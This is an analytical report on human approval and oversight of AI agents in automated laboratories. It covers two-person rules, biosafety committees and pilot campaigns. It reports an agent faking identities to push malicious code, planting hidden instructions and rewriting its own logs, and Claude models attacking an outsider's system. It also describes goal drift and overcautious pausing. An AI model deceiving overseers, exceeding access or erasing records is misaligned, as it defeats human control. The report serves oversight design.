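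The claim about proper handling is the weakest part of the argument. A camera can show a scientist taking a tube from the freezer, but not whether the label matches the contents. Recording also cannot prevent a theft or release unless someone is watching and can intervene in time. If nobody reviews the footage until the next day, it may identify the culprit too late to stop them.

European laboratory heads and scientists made a similar criticism in *European Perspective of 2-Person Rule for Biosafety Level 4 Laboratories* (Ippolito, Nisii and colleagues, 2009). They broadly supported the American directors but thought video was much better at protecting against intruders and theft than at ensuring proper handling. They did not object to pairing itself, but wanted each laboratory to assess the risks before an activity and then decide whether it needed two people. Both groups thought careful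 selection and monitoring of staff mattered most.

Neither group presented a trial or compared accident rates with and without a second person. LeDuc and colleagues cited more than 30 years without a clinical infection or harmful escape. That is good evidence about the safety of routine work, but weak evidence about determined insiders, who are rare and may go undetected. The directors knew the work well, but they were not disinterested, because their own staff would have to follow the rule they were assessing.

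*Biosafety Level-4 Laboratories in Europe* (Nisii, Castilletti and colleagues, 2013) later cited the rule as an example of regulation without documented evidence of effectiveness. Several of its authors had signed the European reply and one, Heinz Feldmann, had signed the American article, so this was not a new judgement by outsiders. The criticism is still fair, but it also applies to the directors' preference for video.

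Federal policy emphasised people's suitability. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal panel, advised against a national programme to screen people for reliability, because it saw little evidence that screening could identify those who would misuse pathogens. The government went further in 2012, when it revised the regulations for select agents, the pathogens and toxins it controls most closely. Laboratories with the most dangerous of these agents had to assess people before granting access and keep monitoring them afterwards. The revision did not impose a general two-person rule, so whether people had to work in pairs depended on each laboratory's risk assessment or its owner's rules.

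### What would carry over to an AI-run laboratory?

The nuclear rule works best when the acts it covers are rare, a correct procedure exists, both partners are competent and screened, and the equipment physically prevents one person from acting alone. An AI-run laboratory already meets some of these conditions and could be set up to meet others.

A laboratory can mostly choose how often the two-person rule applies. Pairing staff for every instrument operation in a run like AutoDNA's would be impossible, but a laboratory that reserves the rule for severe and irreversible actions, such as shipping a pathogen, may need two people only occasionally. The Minot incident is a warning against assuming that applying the rule rarely is enough, because moving missiles was ordinary work for the people involved. Whatever classifies the actions has to identify the rare dangerous one among many that look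 the same.

Only some laboratory actions have a correct procedure to check against. Nuclear crews may use only certified procedures, and if these do not cover a fault, the command must consult engineers and safety staff. Laboratories have comparable procedures for sealing a parcel, sterilising waste or transferring a culture, so two approvers can check the agent's proposal against them. A new experiment may have no such procedure. Two people can confirm that a tube contains the planned DNA sequence without knowing whether an organism with that sequence would be dangerous. A committee or specialists with time to investigate should address that question before the approvers are asked to sign off.

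A well-staffed laboratory has competent partners available, at least during the day. A biochemist able to catch GPT-5's unit error would qualify on that point. In a cloud laboratory, the customer might understand the experiment but not the instrument, while the technician might understand the instrument but not the experiment. Such a pair would not satisfy the nuclear rule, which requires both people to be able to recognise a wrong act, because each would understand only half the action.

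European airlines adopted a weaker version of the two-person rule after a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the aircraft in 2015. They began sending a cabin crew member into the cockpit whenever a pilot left. That person could open the door or raise the alarm but could not be expected to detect a subtle flying error. German airlines had dropped the practice by 2017.

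Laboratories screen their staff less consistently than nuclear custody programs do. BSL-4 staff have passed background checks, but a laboratory that handles ordinary material may know little about its approvers beyond their qualifications. That may be enough to guard against mistakes, but a second approver helps against sabotage only if the two approvers don't conspire.

It is harder to settle whether an agent doing the task counts as one of the two people, as a human doing the task does in nuclear custody. If it does, one human approver is enough. But the agent has not passed a reliability programme, nobody can discipline it, and it may not recognise its own mistake. It is more like an unqualified worker in a no-lone zone, whom the Air Force allows to work only while two qualified people watch. On that reading, the nuclear precedent supports requiring two human approvers besides the agent.

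It also makes the BSL-4 directors' objection more serious. In a launch, one officer calls out the code, the other repeats it, and both turn switches. When an agent runs the experiment, both humans only watch. They would be outside containment, so they would not add to the danger in the room, but they could still become bored or distracted. Giving each of them a concrete job would make the arrangement more like the launch procedure. For example, one could calculate the volumes from the experimental plan while the other reads the label on the container.

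Of these conditions, laboratories are furthest from meeting physical enforcement. No developer of the AI-run laboratories described earlier reports a mechanism that requires two people to release an instrument. Software can require two approvals, and Amazon Web Services already sells this for sensitive operations on its cloud computers. But one person with both passwords, or an agent with access to both accounts, can give both approvals. Two switches 12 feet apart are harder to bypass. A laboratory could secure a drain valve or a freezer with two ordinary padlocks that the agent cannot open, and give each approver the key to one.

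## What does a biosafety committee check?

Two people approving an AI agent's action on the spot can check that the agent is following its plan, but they have little time to judge the biology behind the plan. At American universities, the institutional biosafety committee (IBC) usually makes that judgement. It has the time and expertise, but it often reads the plan weeks before anyone carries it out.

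Institutional biosafety committees oversee recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, which are DNA or RNA that scientists have spliced, copied or built. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, requires compliance with its Guidelines as a condition of its grants. The version now in force is NIH (2024).

A committee needs at least five members who together understand the technology and can assess its risks. At least two must have no other tie to the institution, and they represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. A biological safety officer inspects laboratories and investigates accidents. This officer must sit on the committee if the institution works at BSL-3 or BSL-4, grows more than 10 litres of culture, or studies gene drives (genetic changes that spread through a population faster than ordinary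 inheritance allows). Some plant and animal work requires a containment specialist, and NIH recommends including someone from the technical staff. Members may not review a project they work on or have a financial interest in.

The membership rules neither require nor recommend expertise in robotics or software, so a committee can meet all of them without including anyone who understands how an AI agent chooses its next step.

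### Which experiments need approval?

NIH sorts experiments into six categories, partly by the risk group of the organism. Risk group 1 covers organisms that don't cause disease in healthy adults. Risk group 4 covers those likely to cause serious or lethal disease that doctors usually can't prevent or treat.

| Example | Who must agree before the start |
|---|---|
| Giving a microbe a drug resistance it is not known to acquire naturally, if this could make a disease harder to control | The NIH director and the IBC |
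| Cloning the gene for an extremely potent toxin | NIH's Office of Science Policy and the IBC |
| Transferring genes into a human research participant | The IBC and any other responsible regulator |
| Modifying a pathogen from risk groups 2 to 4, or growing more than 10 litres of a modified culture | The IBC |
| Most work with modified plants that pose little risk to the environment | Nobody; the investigator notifies the IBC at the start, and it reviews the work afterwards |
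| Handling DNA that stays outside cells, organisms and viruses | Nobody; the work is exempt |

Under the Guidelines, an experiment starts when the recombinant or synthetic material enters an organism, a cell or a virus, so designing a sequence on a computer doesn't count as starting one. The mixtures that GPT-5 designed for Ginkgo make protein without living cells, and AutoDNA's nucleic acid test took place in a tube. Both are probably exempt, which means an NIH-funded university could have run either without asking its committee.

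Institutions can set stricter rules. The New Jersey Institute of Technology's *Policy on Biosafety* requires its biosafety committee to approve all research with hazardous biological materials before it starts, whether or not the work involves recombinant DNA.

### One protocol from submission to approval

The principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, makes the first assessment. They work out which category applies, propose a containment level, and sign and date a registration document. It has to state:

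- where the DNA comes from;
- what kind of sequences the laboratory will insert;
- which hosts and vectors it will use, meaning the organisms that receive the DNA and the carriers that deliver it;
- whether it will try to make a foreign gene produce its protein, and which protein;
- what containment it will use.

The minutes in Michigan State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting* (2026) record what happened to one such document in January. The functional genomics project used modified rice and Arabidopsis, a small plant common in genetics research. It was in risk group 1, at the lowest biosafety level, and in the category that requires only notice.

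A committee has to independently assess the containment level, facilities, procedures and staff training. According to minutes from Michigan State, everyone listed had completed their training. The committee approved the registration but asked the investigator for four edits: explain the purpose of the research more fully, remove Arabidopsis from the list of hosts, mention Arabidopsis in the description of the work if it was receiving recombinant DNA, and add information about the possible release of the modified rice.

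The first three edits corrected the form. The fourth addressed an omission about containment, the kind an outside reader is well placed to notice. But the project required only notice, so the national rules allowed the investigator to start on the day they filed the form. The rice could already have been growing when the committee asked about its release. If the project had used a risk group 2 pathogen, the laboratory would have had to wait for the committee's answer.

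The committee periodically reviews research it has approved, and the safety officer, where there is one, inspects the laboratories. The investigator supervises the staff and corrects mistakes that might release material. If an accident at BSL-2 clearly exposes someone, the laboratory must tell NIH immediately. At BSL-3 and BSL-4, even a possible exposure requires an immediate report. The laboratory must report other significant problems and violations of the rules within 30 days.

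### Evidence on how well committees work

It is much harder to say how often committees catch an unsafe plan. One way to test this would be to send many committees the same protocol with a planted flaw and count how many find it. The Guidelines do not require such a test, and NIH instead offers committees a self-assessment tool. The Guidelines also set no deadline for a decision, so there is no national standard for review times.

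Minutes are a partial substitute. A researcher could count, across several hundred sets, how often a committee raised the containment level and how often it only corrected the wording. But the minutes would not show hazards that every member overlooked. Incident reports cover only the accidents that a laboratory noticed and admitted, and nobody can calculate an accident rate from them without knowing how many experiments took place.

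Individual cases show how approved work can drift. In 2010 the University of Wisconsin–Madison suspended a professor's laboratory privileges for five years after his group made antibiotic-resistant strains of *Brucella*, a bacterium that infects livestock and people, without the required approval. Scientists routinely use resistance genes to mark bacteria they have modified, but doing so in a dangerous pathogen can fall into NIH's strictest category. An AI agent looking for a convenient marker could make the same choice in seconds, and the resulting instrument commands would look normal.

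### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Institutions once had to release committee minutes only on request. According to University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), NIH told institutions on 28 March 2025 to post the approved minutes of every meeting held from 1 June. The rule is still in force, and it is why anyone can read about the Michigan State rice.

A larger revision is under way. In September 2025, NIH (2025) launched an initiative to modernise biosafety oversight, and on 19 August 2026 it published a draft policy to replace the Guidelines, with comments open until 19 October. Under NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which contains the draft, the new policy would take effect six months after the final version is published, so the existing Guidelines will apply until well into 2027 at the earliest.

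The draft covers biohazards in general, including unmodified pathogens and toxins. It drops modified plants, so the Michigan State project would no longer need committee review. According to NIH's table of changes (2026), a single member or a small group could approve some lower-risk work on the committee's behalf, which the Guidelines forbid. Each approval would last no more than three years, after which the investigator would have to resubmit the research.

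The draft would make accident reporting faster and more selective. Institutions would notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours and send a full report within 30 days, but would handle minor bites, scratches and low-level exposures themselves. ABSA International (2026), an association of biosafety professionals, had asked in March for risk-based reporting. Institutions would also have to post every incident report online. The draft proposes a national centre to collect anonymised data on accidents and near misses. NIH would not use voluntarily reported information against an institution unless the incident had caused an infection or an environmental release. The centre could supply some of the missing evidence on performance.

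The most dangerous research now has separate rules. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The term covers work that makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways, such as by helping it spread more easily or resist treatment, and that could seriously damage society. Research that might have such a result can receive federal money only if an independent national body first confirms that it falls outside the ban.

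Before that body sees a proposal, the investigator and a new institutional review entity must assess the risks and write a plan to reduce them. The entity needs at least five members with expertise in the life sciences. The government encourages institutions to include people from the biosafety committee on it but doesn't require this, so a different group may make the hardest judgements.

Most of this oversight system does not exist yet. The deadlines, counted from July, are 18 October for the national body, 17 November for the agencies' guidance, and 16 January 2027 for the institutional entities. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* stated in early September that all potential gain-of-function projects remained paused until NIH set its own requirements. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that some infectious disease and biosafety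 experts object to the policy because they are concerned that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

### When the plan changes every hour

The national body should aim to finish a review within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. An agent that revised its experiment every hour would make 2,160 revisions in 90 days, and about 700 between the meetings of a local committee that met monthly. Nobody could review them all, and most would not need it, so the rules have to specify which changes require review.

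The present Guidelines don't define clearly which changes need approval. An investigator may not modify research that needs prior approval until the committee has approved the modification. Read literally, this could include a longer incubation, though the examples NIH gives are more substantial, namely a new source of DNA or a new host and vector. The draft has a clearer test, which is whether a change could affect the original biosafety assessment.

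Here is how the two sets of rules would probably treat some changes an agent might make to approved work with a modified bacterium.

| The agent's change | New review? |
|---|---|
| Incubating the culture for 40 minutes instead of 30 | Probably not, because the risk stays the same |
| Inserting a gene from a different organism | Yes, because the source of the DNA has changed |
| Putting the same gene into a different host | Yes, because the host may be more dangerous or harder to contain |
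| Growing 12 litres instead of one | Yes, because work above 10 litres needs the committee's approval |
| Mixing the culture in a way that releases droplets into the air | Yes under the draft, if the droplets add to the risk; the Guidelines are less clear |

If the committee's approval listed hosts and set a volume limit, it would work like campaign approval, and interlocks could enforce most of the table. The last row is harder to enforce because the change might appear in the agent's code only as a higher mixing speed, and someone has to know that the speed matters for this organism in this vessel.

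Sequences are harder still to review. Suppose an agent designs 5,000 variants of one approved gene. If the registration describes the inserted DNA broadly, as variants of that gene, it covers all 5,000, though the committee has assessed none of them. If it lists exact sequences, every new variant needs an amendment. Under the draft, reviewers should first assume that each sequence will work as it did in its original organism, and consider whether a combination could be worse than its parts. That is sensible advice for a person assessing a few constructs, but a committee would need computational help to apply it to thousands.

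The draft counts organisms made by synthetic biology together with artificial intelligence as an example of "novel" agents. If the standard biosafety manual gives no risk group or minimum containment for such an organism, NIH has to set the containment level before the committee can approve the work. This would repeatedly delay a laboratory whose AI agent often designed new organisms.

The draft lets one committee member approve minor amendments. That person could answer the same day, which suits an agent's pace far better than a monthly meeting, and would report the approval to the full committee at its next meeting. But someone must first decide that a change is minor, and if the agent does so, it is classifying its own actions.

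The gain-of-function policy handles change differently, because it also covers results. An experiment counts as dangerous if it achieves one of the listed effects, even if nobody intended it. Investigators must assess their federally funded research continuously. If it may have met this definition, they must stop immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. This approach suits a changing experiment better than approval of a fixed plan does, but it depends on someone examining the results as they arrive. An agent could run several more rounds overnight before a person saw the result that should have stopped the work.

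### Who answers for the agent?

All of these rules hold a human responsible. The Guidelines make the principal investigator responsible for full compliance, and the gain-of-function policy defines that role as the senior or key *person* who seeks or receives federal research money. The investigator must confirm in writing whether a proposal is potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, and can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years for failing to recognise and report an unexpected case. An AI agent can't meaningfully sign such a statement, and losing its grants wouldn't matter to it.

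The investigator can be responsible for a change without knowing about it. Rules on supervision assume that the work is done by staff whom the investigator trains and corrects. A technician who wants to switch to another host will normally tell someone, but an agent will do so only if its developers or the laboratory have arranged it. Under the draft, carrying out research without the committee's approval is a violation that the institution must report to NIH within 24 hours, at any biosafety level. An agent that switched hosts outside working hours could therefore put its investigator in breach before anyone had read the log.

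It would help if the registration document named the person who receives the agent's proposed changes and stated what the agent may alter without asking. Neither the Guidelines nor the draft requires this.

### Laboratories outside the system

Whether a laboratory needs a committee depends largely on funding. The Guidelines bind any institution that receives NIH support for recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid research, and they cover all such research there, including projects that NIH doesn't fund. Everyone else may follow them voluntarily. The draft would bind any institution that receives NIH money for any purpose.

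| Who commissions the experiment, and where | Present Guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| A university with NIH grants for recombinant research, in its own laboratory | Binding | Binding |
| A university with NIH grants only for other research, in its own laboratory | Voluntary | Binding |
| A university with NIH grants for recombinant research, in a private cloud laboratory | Binding on the university as sponsor | Binding on the university as sponsor |
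| A company without NIH money, in a cloud laboratory without NIH money | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The third row depends on the word "sponsored", which appears in both documents. It seems to cover an experiment that a university pays a cloud laboratory to run. The university's committee is supposed to examine the facilities and staff training, but it may never have visited the laboratory, so it would have to rely on the company's description or on a committee at the company.

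The fourth row shows the main gap. A start-up could rent time in a private cloud laboratory, give an agent a goal and modify bacteria without any committee seeing the plan. Some companies set up committees voluntarily, and the Guidelines relax the conflict-of-interest rule for them. An employee with a direct financial interest in a project may help to approve it if they don't work on it, but an outside member with such an interest may not.

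Federal regulations on select agents cover part of the gap because they apply to every laboratory, whatever its funding. That includes many public health laboratories, most of which take no part in NIH-sponsored research, according to the Association of Public Health Laboratories' *National Institute of Health Launches Biosafety Modernization Initiative*. But the regulations apply only to listed agents, and an organism that an AI system has just designed may not resemble anything on the list.

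ABSA International asked for a single framework for assessing biological risk regardless of who funds the work. NIH's draft doesn't provide one, because NIH enforces its policy through the terms of its grants. The gain-of-function policy also relies on federal funding for enforcement. It "strongly encourages" institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight and says they may otherwise lose access to future federal money. It also says that stopping such research everywhere would take further legislation. The policy doesn't cover purely computational research unless a foreign institution or person of concern is involved, but it does apply when a federally funded laboratory proposes to build a dangerous design.

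If neither the customer nor the operator of a cloud laboratory receives NIH funding, nobody has to give the same reviewer both the customer's information and the operator's.

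## What can sign-off catch, and what gets past it?

To refuse a dangerous action, an approver has to see the facts that make it dangerous and know enough to understand them. In a cloud laboratory, those facts may be split between the technician, who sees every command, and the customer's own reviewer, who knows what the commands are for. Either could then approve something dangerous in good faith.

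Which facts matter depends on the source of the danger. The agent may make a technical mistake or drift from its assigned goal, or a user may intend harm. Someone may have tampered with the information the agent relies on, or the experiment may carry an unrecognised hazard.

### Technical mistakes

Technical mistakes are the easiest to catch, because the approver can often compare the request with a correct one. A biochemist could have caught GPT-5's unit error at Ginkgo from the list of what each well would contain. To catch such mistakes, the approver generally needs to see the materials, the amounts and the state of the equipment, and to know what is normal for that experiment.

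The state of the equipment is hard to judge from a desk. Carnegie Mellon University was one of the first users of Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard. Its agent ran a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and several cameras, which were connected to three computers with incompatible software. According to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the partners' own accounts, the researchers deliberately created six faults:

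- a missing plate;
- a rotated plate;
- a reader that was already busy;
- a disconnected camera;
- a device that did not respond;
- an active emergency stop.

The system blocked all six faults before any device moved. An approver who saw only a command to move the plate to the reader would probably have agreed to it each time, because nothing was wrong with the command. Interlocks are better suited to such faults because they can check the equipment before every movement. But noze cautions that six faults are a small sample and that the researchers chose them, so the test cannot show how the system handles faults they did not anticipate.

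In the same pilot, the agent made a decision that these checks did not cover. It was measuring how a response changed with dose, and its first run started at too high a concentration to give a usable curve. It discarded the plate, halved the top concentration, ran a fresh plate and accepted the result without asking anyone. That was good practice with a cheap plate, but if the plate had held the last of a patient's tissue, discarding it would have been irreversible, and there would have been no equipment fault to stop the agent.

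At the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude misread a physical fault while using a liquid handler, an arm and a plate reader to measure the protein in samples. It had to find a good speed for drawing up each liquid, and chose about 140 microlitres a second for water and 10 for a protein solution, which Genentech's experts thought reasonable. It also recovered by itself when the machine failed to pick up a pipette tip.

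Claude had more trouble with bubbles, which distort the volume that the pipette draws up and interfere with its sensors. When they caused an error, Claude retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and produced more bubbles. Anthropic reported that the researchers had to guide Claude to recognize foaming as a physical failure and not a software bug. After they told it to move to a clean well and mix less, it did so for the rest of the run.

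If each retry had needed sign-off, the request would have listed a well, a volume and a new speed, and a software engineer could easily have approved it. The approver would have needed a picture of the well, or experience of how protein solutions foam, to see a reason to refuse.

The pilots suggest that an agent allowed to decide when to ask for confirmation can ask too seldom or too often. Claude kept retrying at Genentech. At QuEra Computing, which builds quantum computers, Claude often waited for confirmation before making laser adjustments it rated as only slightly risky, and some experiments sat paused all night. QuEra's team preferred too much caution to too little. That is reasonable when a delay wastes only a night of laser time, but an overnight delay in an experiment with living cells may kill them.

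### What the software stopped in Toronto

A campaign at the University of Toronto, published in November 2026, provides a detailed record of what happens after sign-off. It took place in the laboratory described in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, where a person approves the agent's plan before anything enters the instrument's queue.

The researchers wanted to find the best way to turn p-toluidine, a simple organic compound, into a dye. The agent proposed six chemical treatments at four strengths, and chemists reviewed the design. People prepared 28 small reactions by hand, including four controls. The agent then chose which wells to measure and interpreted the results. Each measurement used one injection, a tiny amount of sample whose components the instrument separates and identifies partly by mass.

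The researcher had to turn on a switch before the agent could use the instrument, and separately approve the plan shown on an approval card in the software.

The agent made 465 tool calls to read files, analyse data and operate the instrument, among other tasks. Software refused or deferred 12 of the calls.

| Why the software refused or deferred the request | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 |
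| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |
| The researcher had not yet switched on the agent's access | 1 |

Only the last refusal stopped the agent from making a decision reserved for a person. The agent had tried to inject a sample directly, and after the refusal it posted the request in the project's chat room for the researcher to review. The other 11 refusals kept the work in order, for example by preventing a loop of identical requests. Software does this better than a person could, because it never loses track of the queue.

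The Toronto team describes its checks as operational. The checks control which actions reach the instrument but do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous. A request to measure an explosive mixture would have passed if the well was registered, the method was approved and the instrument was free. The 12 refusals therefore do not show how many dangerous requests such a system would stop.

The campaign also exposed a gap in the approval procedure. About 20 minutes after approving the plan, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign record, outside the approval procedure. The campaign used 20 injections and so stayed within the original limit.

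The change did no harm, and the researcher had good reason to make it. But the software compares each request with whatever limit is in the record, so anyone able to edit the record could loosen the limit without a new sign-off, and the checks would still run normally. The limit also did not count 12 injections made outside the campaign, 11 of them before the researcher approved it. An approver who reads "20 injections" on a card needs to know which injections count toward the 20.

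The researcher sent no messages for 8 hours and 27 minutes, while the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. Campaign approval is meant to allow long unattended runs, but oversight during them depends entirely on the limits and checks that people set beforehand. The researchers never used the emergency stop during the campaign. It is designed to block new requests, but it does not interrupt an injection already under way.

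### Drift from the assigned goal

An agent can stay within every limit and still fail to do what the user wanted. The Toronto team later replayed its measurements through a simulated instrument, giving the agent different injection limits. The agent typically measured the best well at around its seventh injection. But when the limit was 28, enough for every well, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well on its 21st injection, although its prompt told it to minimise injections.

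This happened in a single replay, so it may have been chance, and the loss would have been only a few hours of machine time. Still, someone approving each injection would have found it hard to catch, because every request was for a permitted well with a permitted method. The approver would have had to remember the original instruction and compare it with the whole sequence.

Drift can be far more serious. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed an incident from its own cybersecurity tests. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The Decoder's *An AI agent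 went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that one fake account claimed to have reviewed the code and found it clean, and another thanked it for the independent review. The maintainer refused the code.

AISI found that the agent was trying to complete a hard task. Nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone. In some runs a faulty prompt made the intended solution seem impossible, but in others the agent behaved this way even with the instructions it needed.

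The maintainer was in effect an approver, and refused despite the agent's persistent efforts to get approval. It helped that the maintainer could inspect the code directly, whatever the supposed reviewers wrote about it. But one refusal cannot show how many maintainers would have accepted the code. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

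To catch an agent drifting from its goal in a laboratory, the approver must see the goal as the user first stated it, the current plan, and how the requested action is supposed to serve that goal. They must also know the task well enough to recognise when an action goes beyond it. For example, a request to order material from a new supplier looks like initiative to an approver who doesn't know that the experiment needs no new material.

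The approver also needs a history that the agent cannot rewrite. In AISI's incident, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless after someone publicly challenged the code. The Toronto software prevents the agent from altering the record of its tool calls, which is a sensible precaution even with an agent that has behaved well.

### When the user intends the harm

In Toronto, the researcher who gave the agent its task also approved the campaign. This works well against mistakes, because the user knows best what they meant, but it gives no protection against a user who intends harm. That user would approve the plan they asked for, and the log would record a genuine sign-off by an authorised user. Requiring approval for every step wouldn't help, because the same person would approve each one.

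The approver has to be independent of the user, which usually means choosing someone who knows less about the experiment. The approver must see who the user is, what the experiment will produce, how much of it, and where it will go, and must know enough biology or chemistry to judge how the product could be misused. Checking that the procedure fits the stated purpose isn't enough, because a malicious user can write a plausible purpose. The quantity and delivery address are harder to disguise because the laboratory itself measures and ships the product.

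A malicious user can also split a harmful plan into parts that look acceptable, and the same thing can happen by accident. For example, an agent might ask to empty leftover bleach into a waste tank, and the approver agrees because it looks like routine disposal. That afternoon the agent asks to empty an acid into the same tank, and a different approver agrees for the same reason. Each approver judged the request on the screen correctly, but neither could see what the other had approved, and the mixture gives off chlorine, a poisonous gas.

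*The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2*, an opinion article in Homeland Security News Wire, argues that steps such as retrieving a paper, comparing a sequence and suggesting an experimental design may each be unobjectionable but can together lead to an unsafe result. It argues that supervisors should therefore follow the agent's plan as it changes. They would need records of the original objective, every revision, the data the agent used, its requests for more access, and earlier approvals and refusals. Records of refusals are particularly useful because a user refused by one approver can reword the request for another.

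Such monitoring has drawbacks. Homeland Security News Wire acknowledges that treating ordinary biomedical questions as suspicious would hamper legitimate research and could drive it to places with less oversight. The records also cover only what happens within one laboratory. If a user orders part of the work from one company and the rest from another, each company's approver sees only a harmless fragment. Better displays can link the steps within one system but cannot show work that the laboratory doesn't know about.

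Fastly, an internet infrastructure company, points out in its blog post *Building for the Model Hardware Standard* that repeated commands can wear out a machine even when each one is legitimate. Its prototype therefore limits how often an authorised agent may use a device.

### Tampered or false input

An agent bases its actions on protocols, database entries, labels and sensor readings, so anyone who can change these can influence the experiment without being the agent's user. In AISI's incident, the agent also tried to plant hidden instructions where other AI systems might read and follow them. A laboratory agent could come across similar instructions in a document it downloaded for an honest scientist.

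An approver can miss false information when the user is trustworthy and the purpose is legitimate. If someone has changed the database entry for a tube, the agent's plan and the approval screen may both repeat the false entry, and the approver can mistake their agreement for confirmation. Something similar happened at Minot, where staff treated nuclear-armed missiles as unarmed.

The Toronto campaign had a harmless example of a record that did not match the material. The agent could measure only wells that people had registered, but registration describes what should be in a well. Two wells gave no usable data, and the agent flagged them as possible failed transfers. Someone reading the approval card could not have spotted the problem, because the card listed both wells among those to measure.

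To refuse a request based on false input, the approver must know where each item on the screen comes from and be able to check it without relying on the same record. They could read the label on the tube, get the certificate directly from the supplier, or test a drop of the contents. They should also see the user's original message. In Toronto, the agent wrote the objective on the approval card based on the researcher's request. The researcher could compare the two from memory, but an independent approver would have only the agent's version.

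Input can also be false without anyone tampering with it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

In one incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its assigned target unreachable, tried eight times to leave the task, and then attacked an outsider's machine. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the possibility that the machine belonged to an unrelated third party came up in only 1 per cent of the blocks in the agent's reasoning. Checking who owned the machine would therefore have helped an approver much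 more than reading that reasoning, which would have given little warning.

Laboratories have simulations too. A setting in the Toronto software replaces the real instrument with a simulated one and leaves the rest of the system in place. An approver who mistakes a real run for a simulated one may agree to something they would otherwise refuse, so approvers must be able to check whether the real instrument is connected.

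### Hazards nobody recognised

Some hazards are known to science but not to the people working on an experiment. A chemist may not know that two reagents react violently, even though the reaction has been in the literature for decades. An approver from the right field or software that searches for known hazards could catch this. The Toronto team suggests adding a chemical-safety agent, El Agente Seguro, to assess an experiment before a person approves its limits. That would give the approver the chemical information that the operational checks lack.

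No search will find a hazard that nobody knows about, so the approver cannot refuse because of it, but they can still refuse because too little is known. To do so, they need to see what is new about the request, such as an untested combination or a larger scale, and how the closest known experiments turned out. They also have to be willing to say that they don't know, which is difficult when a colleague is waiting and they have no specific objection to give.

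A laboratory can limit the damage from surprises by working with small amounts. The Toronto reactions were only 0.2 millilitres each, so a violent one would have involved very little material. Small amounts help much less if the product can multiply.

Examining results can also reveal problems that prior approval cannot. In the weakest Toronto reactions, the measurements showed an unexpected carbon-rich impurity whose signal overlapped with the dye's, so the agent reported its dye figures for those reactions as upper limits. The impurity was found only after the reactions had run for 16 hours, so prior approval would not have helped if it had been dangerous.

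### How often would a refusal be right?

Even when an approver is able to recognise a hazard, most of the requests they see will be safe. Here is an invented example. A laboratory's agent makes 2,000 requests a year, and 4 of them are hazardous. One approver reads them all, stops 70 per cent of the hazardous ones and wrongly refuses 2 per cent of the safe ones. On average, the year looks like this:

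| | Hazardous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 2.8 | 39.9 | 42.7 |
| Approved | 1.2 | 1,956.1 | 1,957.3 |
| Total | 4 | 1,996 | 2,000 |

The approver stops 2.8 hazards, misses 1.2 and refuses about 40 safe requests, so only about 1 refusal in 15 is correct. They decide correctly on 98 per cent of the safe requests, but there are so many of these that a small error rate produces far more mistaken refusals than correct ones.

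The approver needlessly refuses about 14 requests for every hazard stopped. At five minutes a request, reading requests takes about 167 hours a year, or 60 hours for each hazard stopped. This is well worth the effort if the hazard is a fatal infection, but not if it is a spoiled plate of cheap reagents.

For a catastrophic hazard, the misses matter more than the average suggests. If the approver has an independent 70 per cent chance of stopping each hazardous request, the chance of stopping all four in a year is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. At least one would get through in roughly three years out of four.

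If fewer safe requests went to the approver, a larger share of refusals would be correct. Suppose reliable rules cleared 1,800 of the safe requests automatically and sent the other 200, including all 4 hazards, to the same approver. The approver would still stop 2.8 hazards but wrongly refuse only about 4 safe requests, so about 2 refusals in 5 would be right. Reading the 200 requests would take less than 17 hours. However, any hazardous request the rules wrongly cleared would never reach the approver.

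The 70 per cent figure is also an average, so it doesn't show how the catch rate differs between hazards. If three of the four were technical mistakes and the fourth was a danger nobody had recognised, the approver could stop 93 per cent of the mistakes and none of the unrecognised danger and still average 70 per cent. The result would be the same if the fourth came from a malicious user who approved their own requests. More careful reading could bring the 93 per cent closer to 100, but it wouldn't help stop the fourth hazard.

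The calculation also assumes that the approver reads the last request of the year as carefully as the first. After hundreds of harmless requests, they may well read less carefully.

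## Why do approvers stop looking closely?

An approver who knows what a hazardous request looks like can still approve one if they don't check it closely. In the example above, 1,996 of the year's 2,000 requests are safe, and the agent that writes them is almost always right. Psychologists have studied similar jobs, including flying with automated aids, reading mammograms and screening luggage. They have found four mechanisms that people often group together as complacency or fatigue. The mechanisms have different causes, so a measure that helps with one may do nothing for another.

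| Mechanism | What goes wrong | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The approver accepts the machine's output without checking it | Checking takes much more effort than accepting |
| Complacency under workload | The approver attends to other work and stops monitoring the machine | Competing tasks and a machine that performs steadily |
| Habituation | The approver reacts less to a request because it resembles many earlier ones | Repetition |
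| Rare-target effect | The approver demands more evidence before treating anything as a hazard | Hazards that almost never occur |

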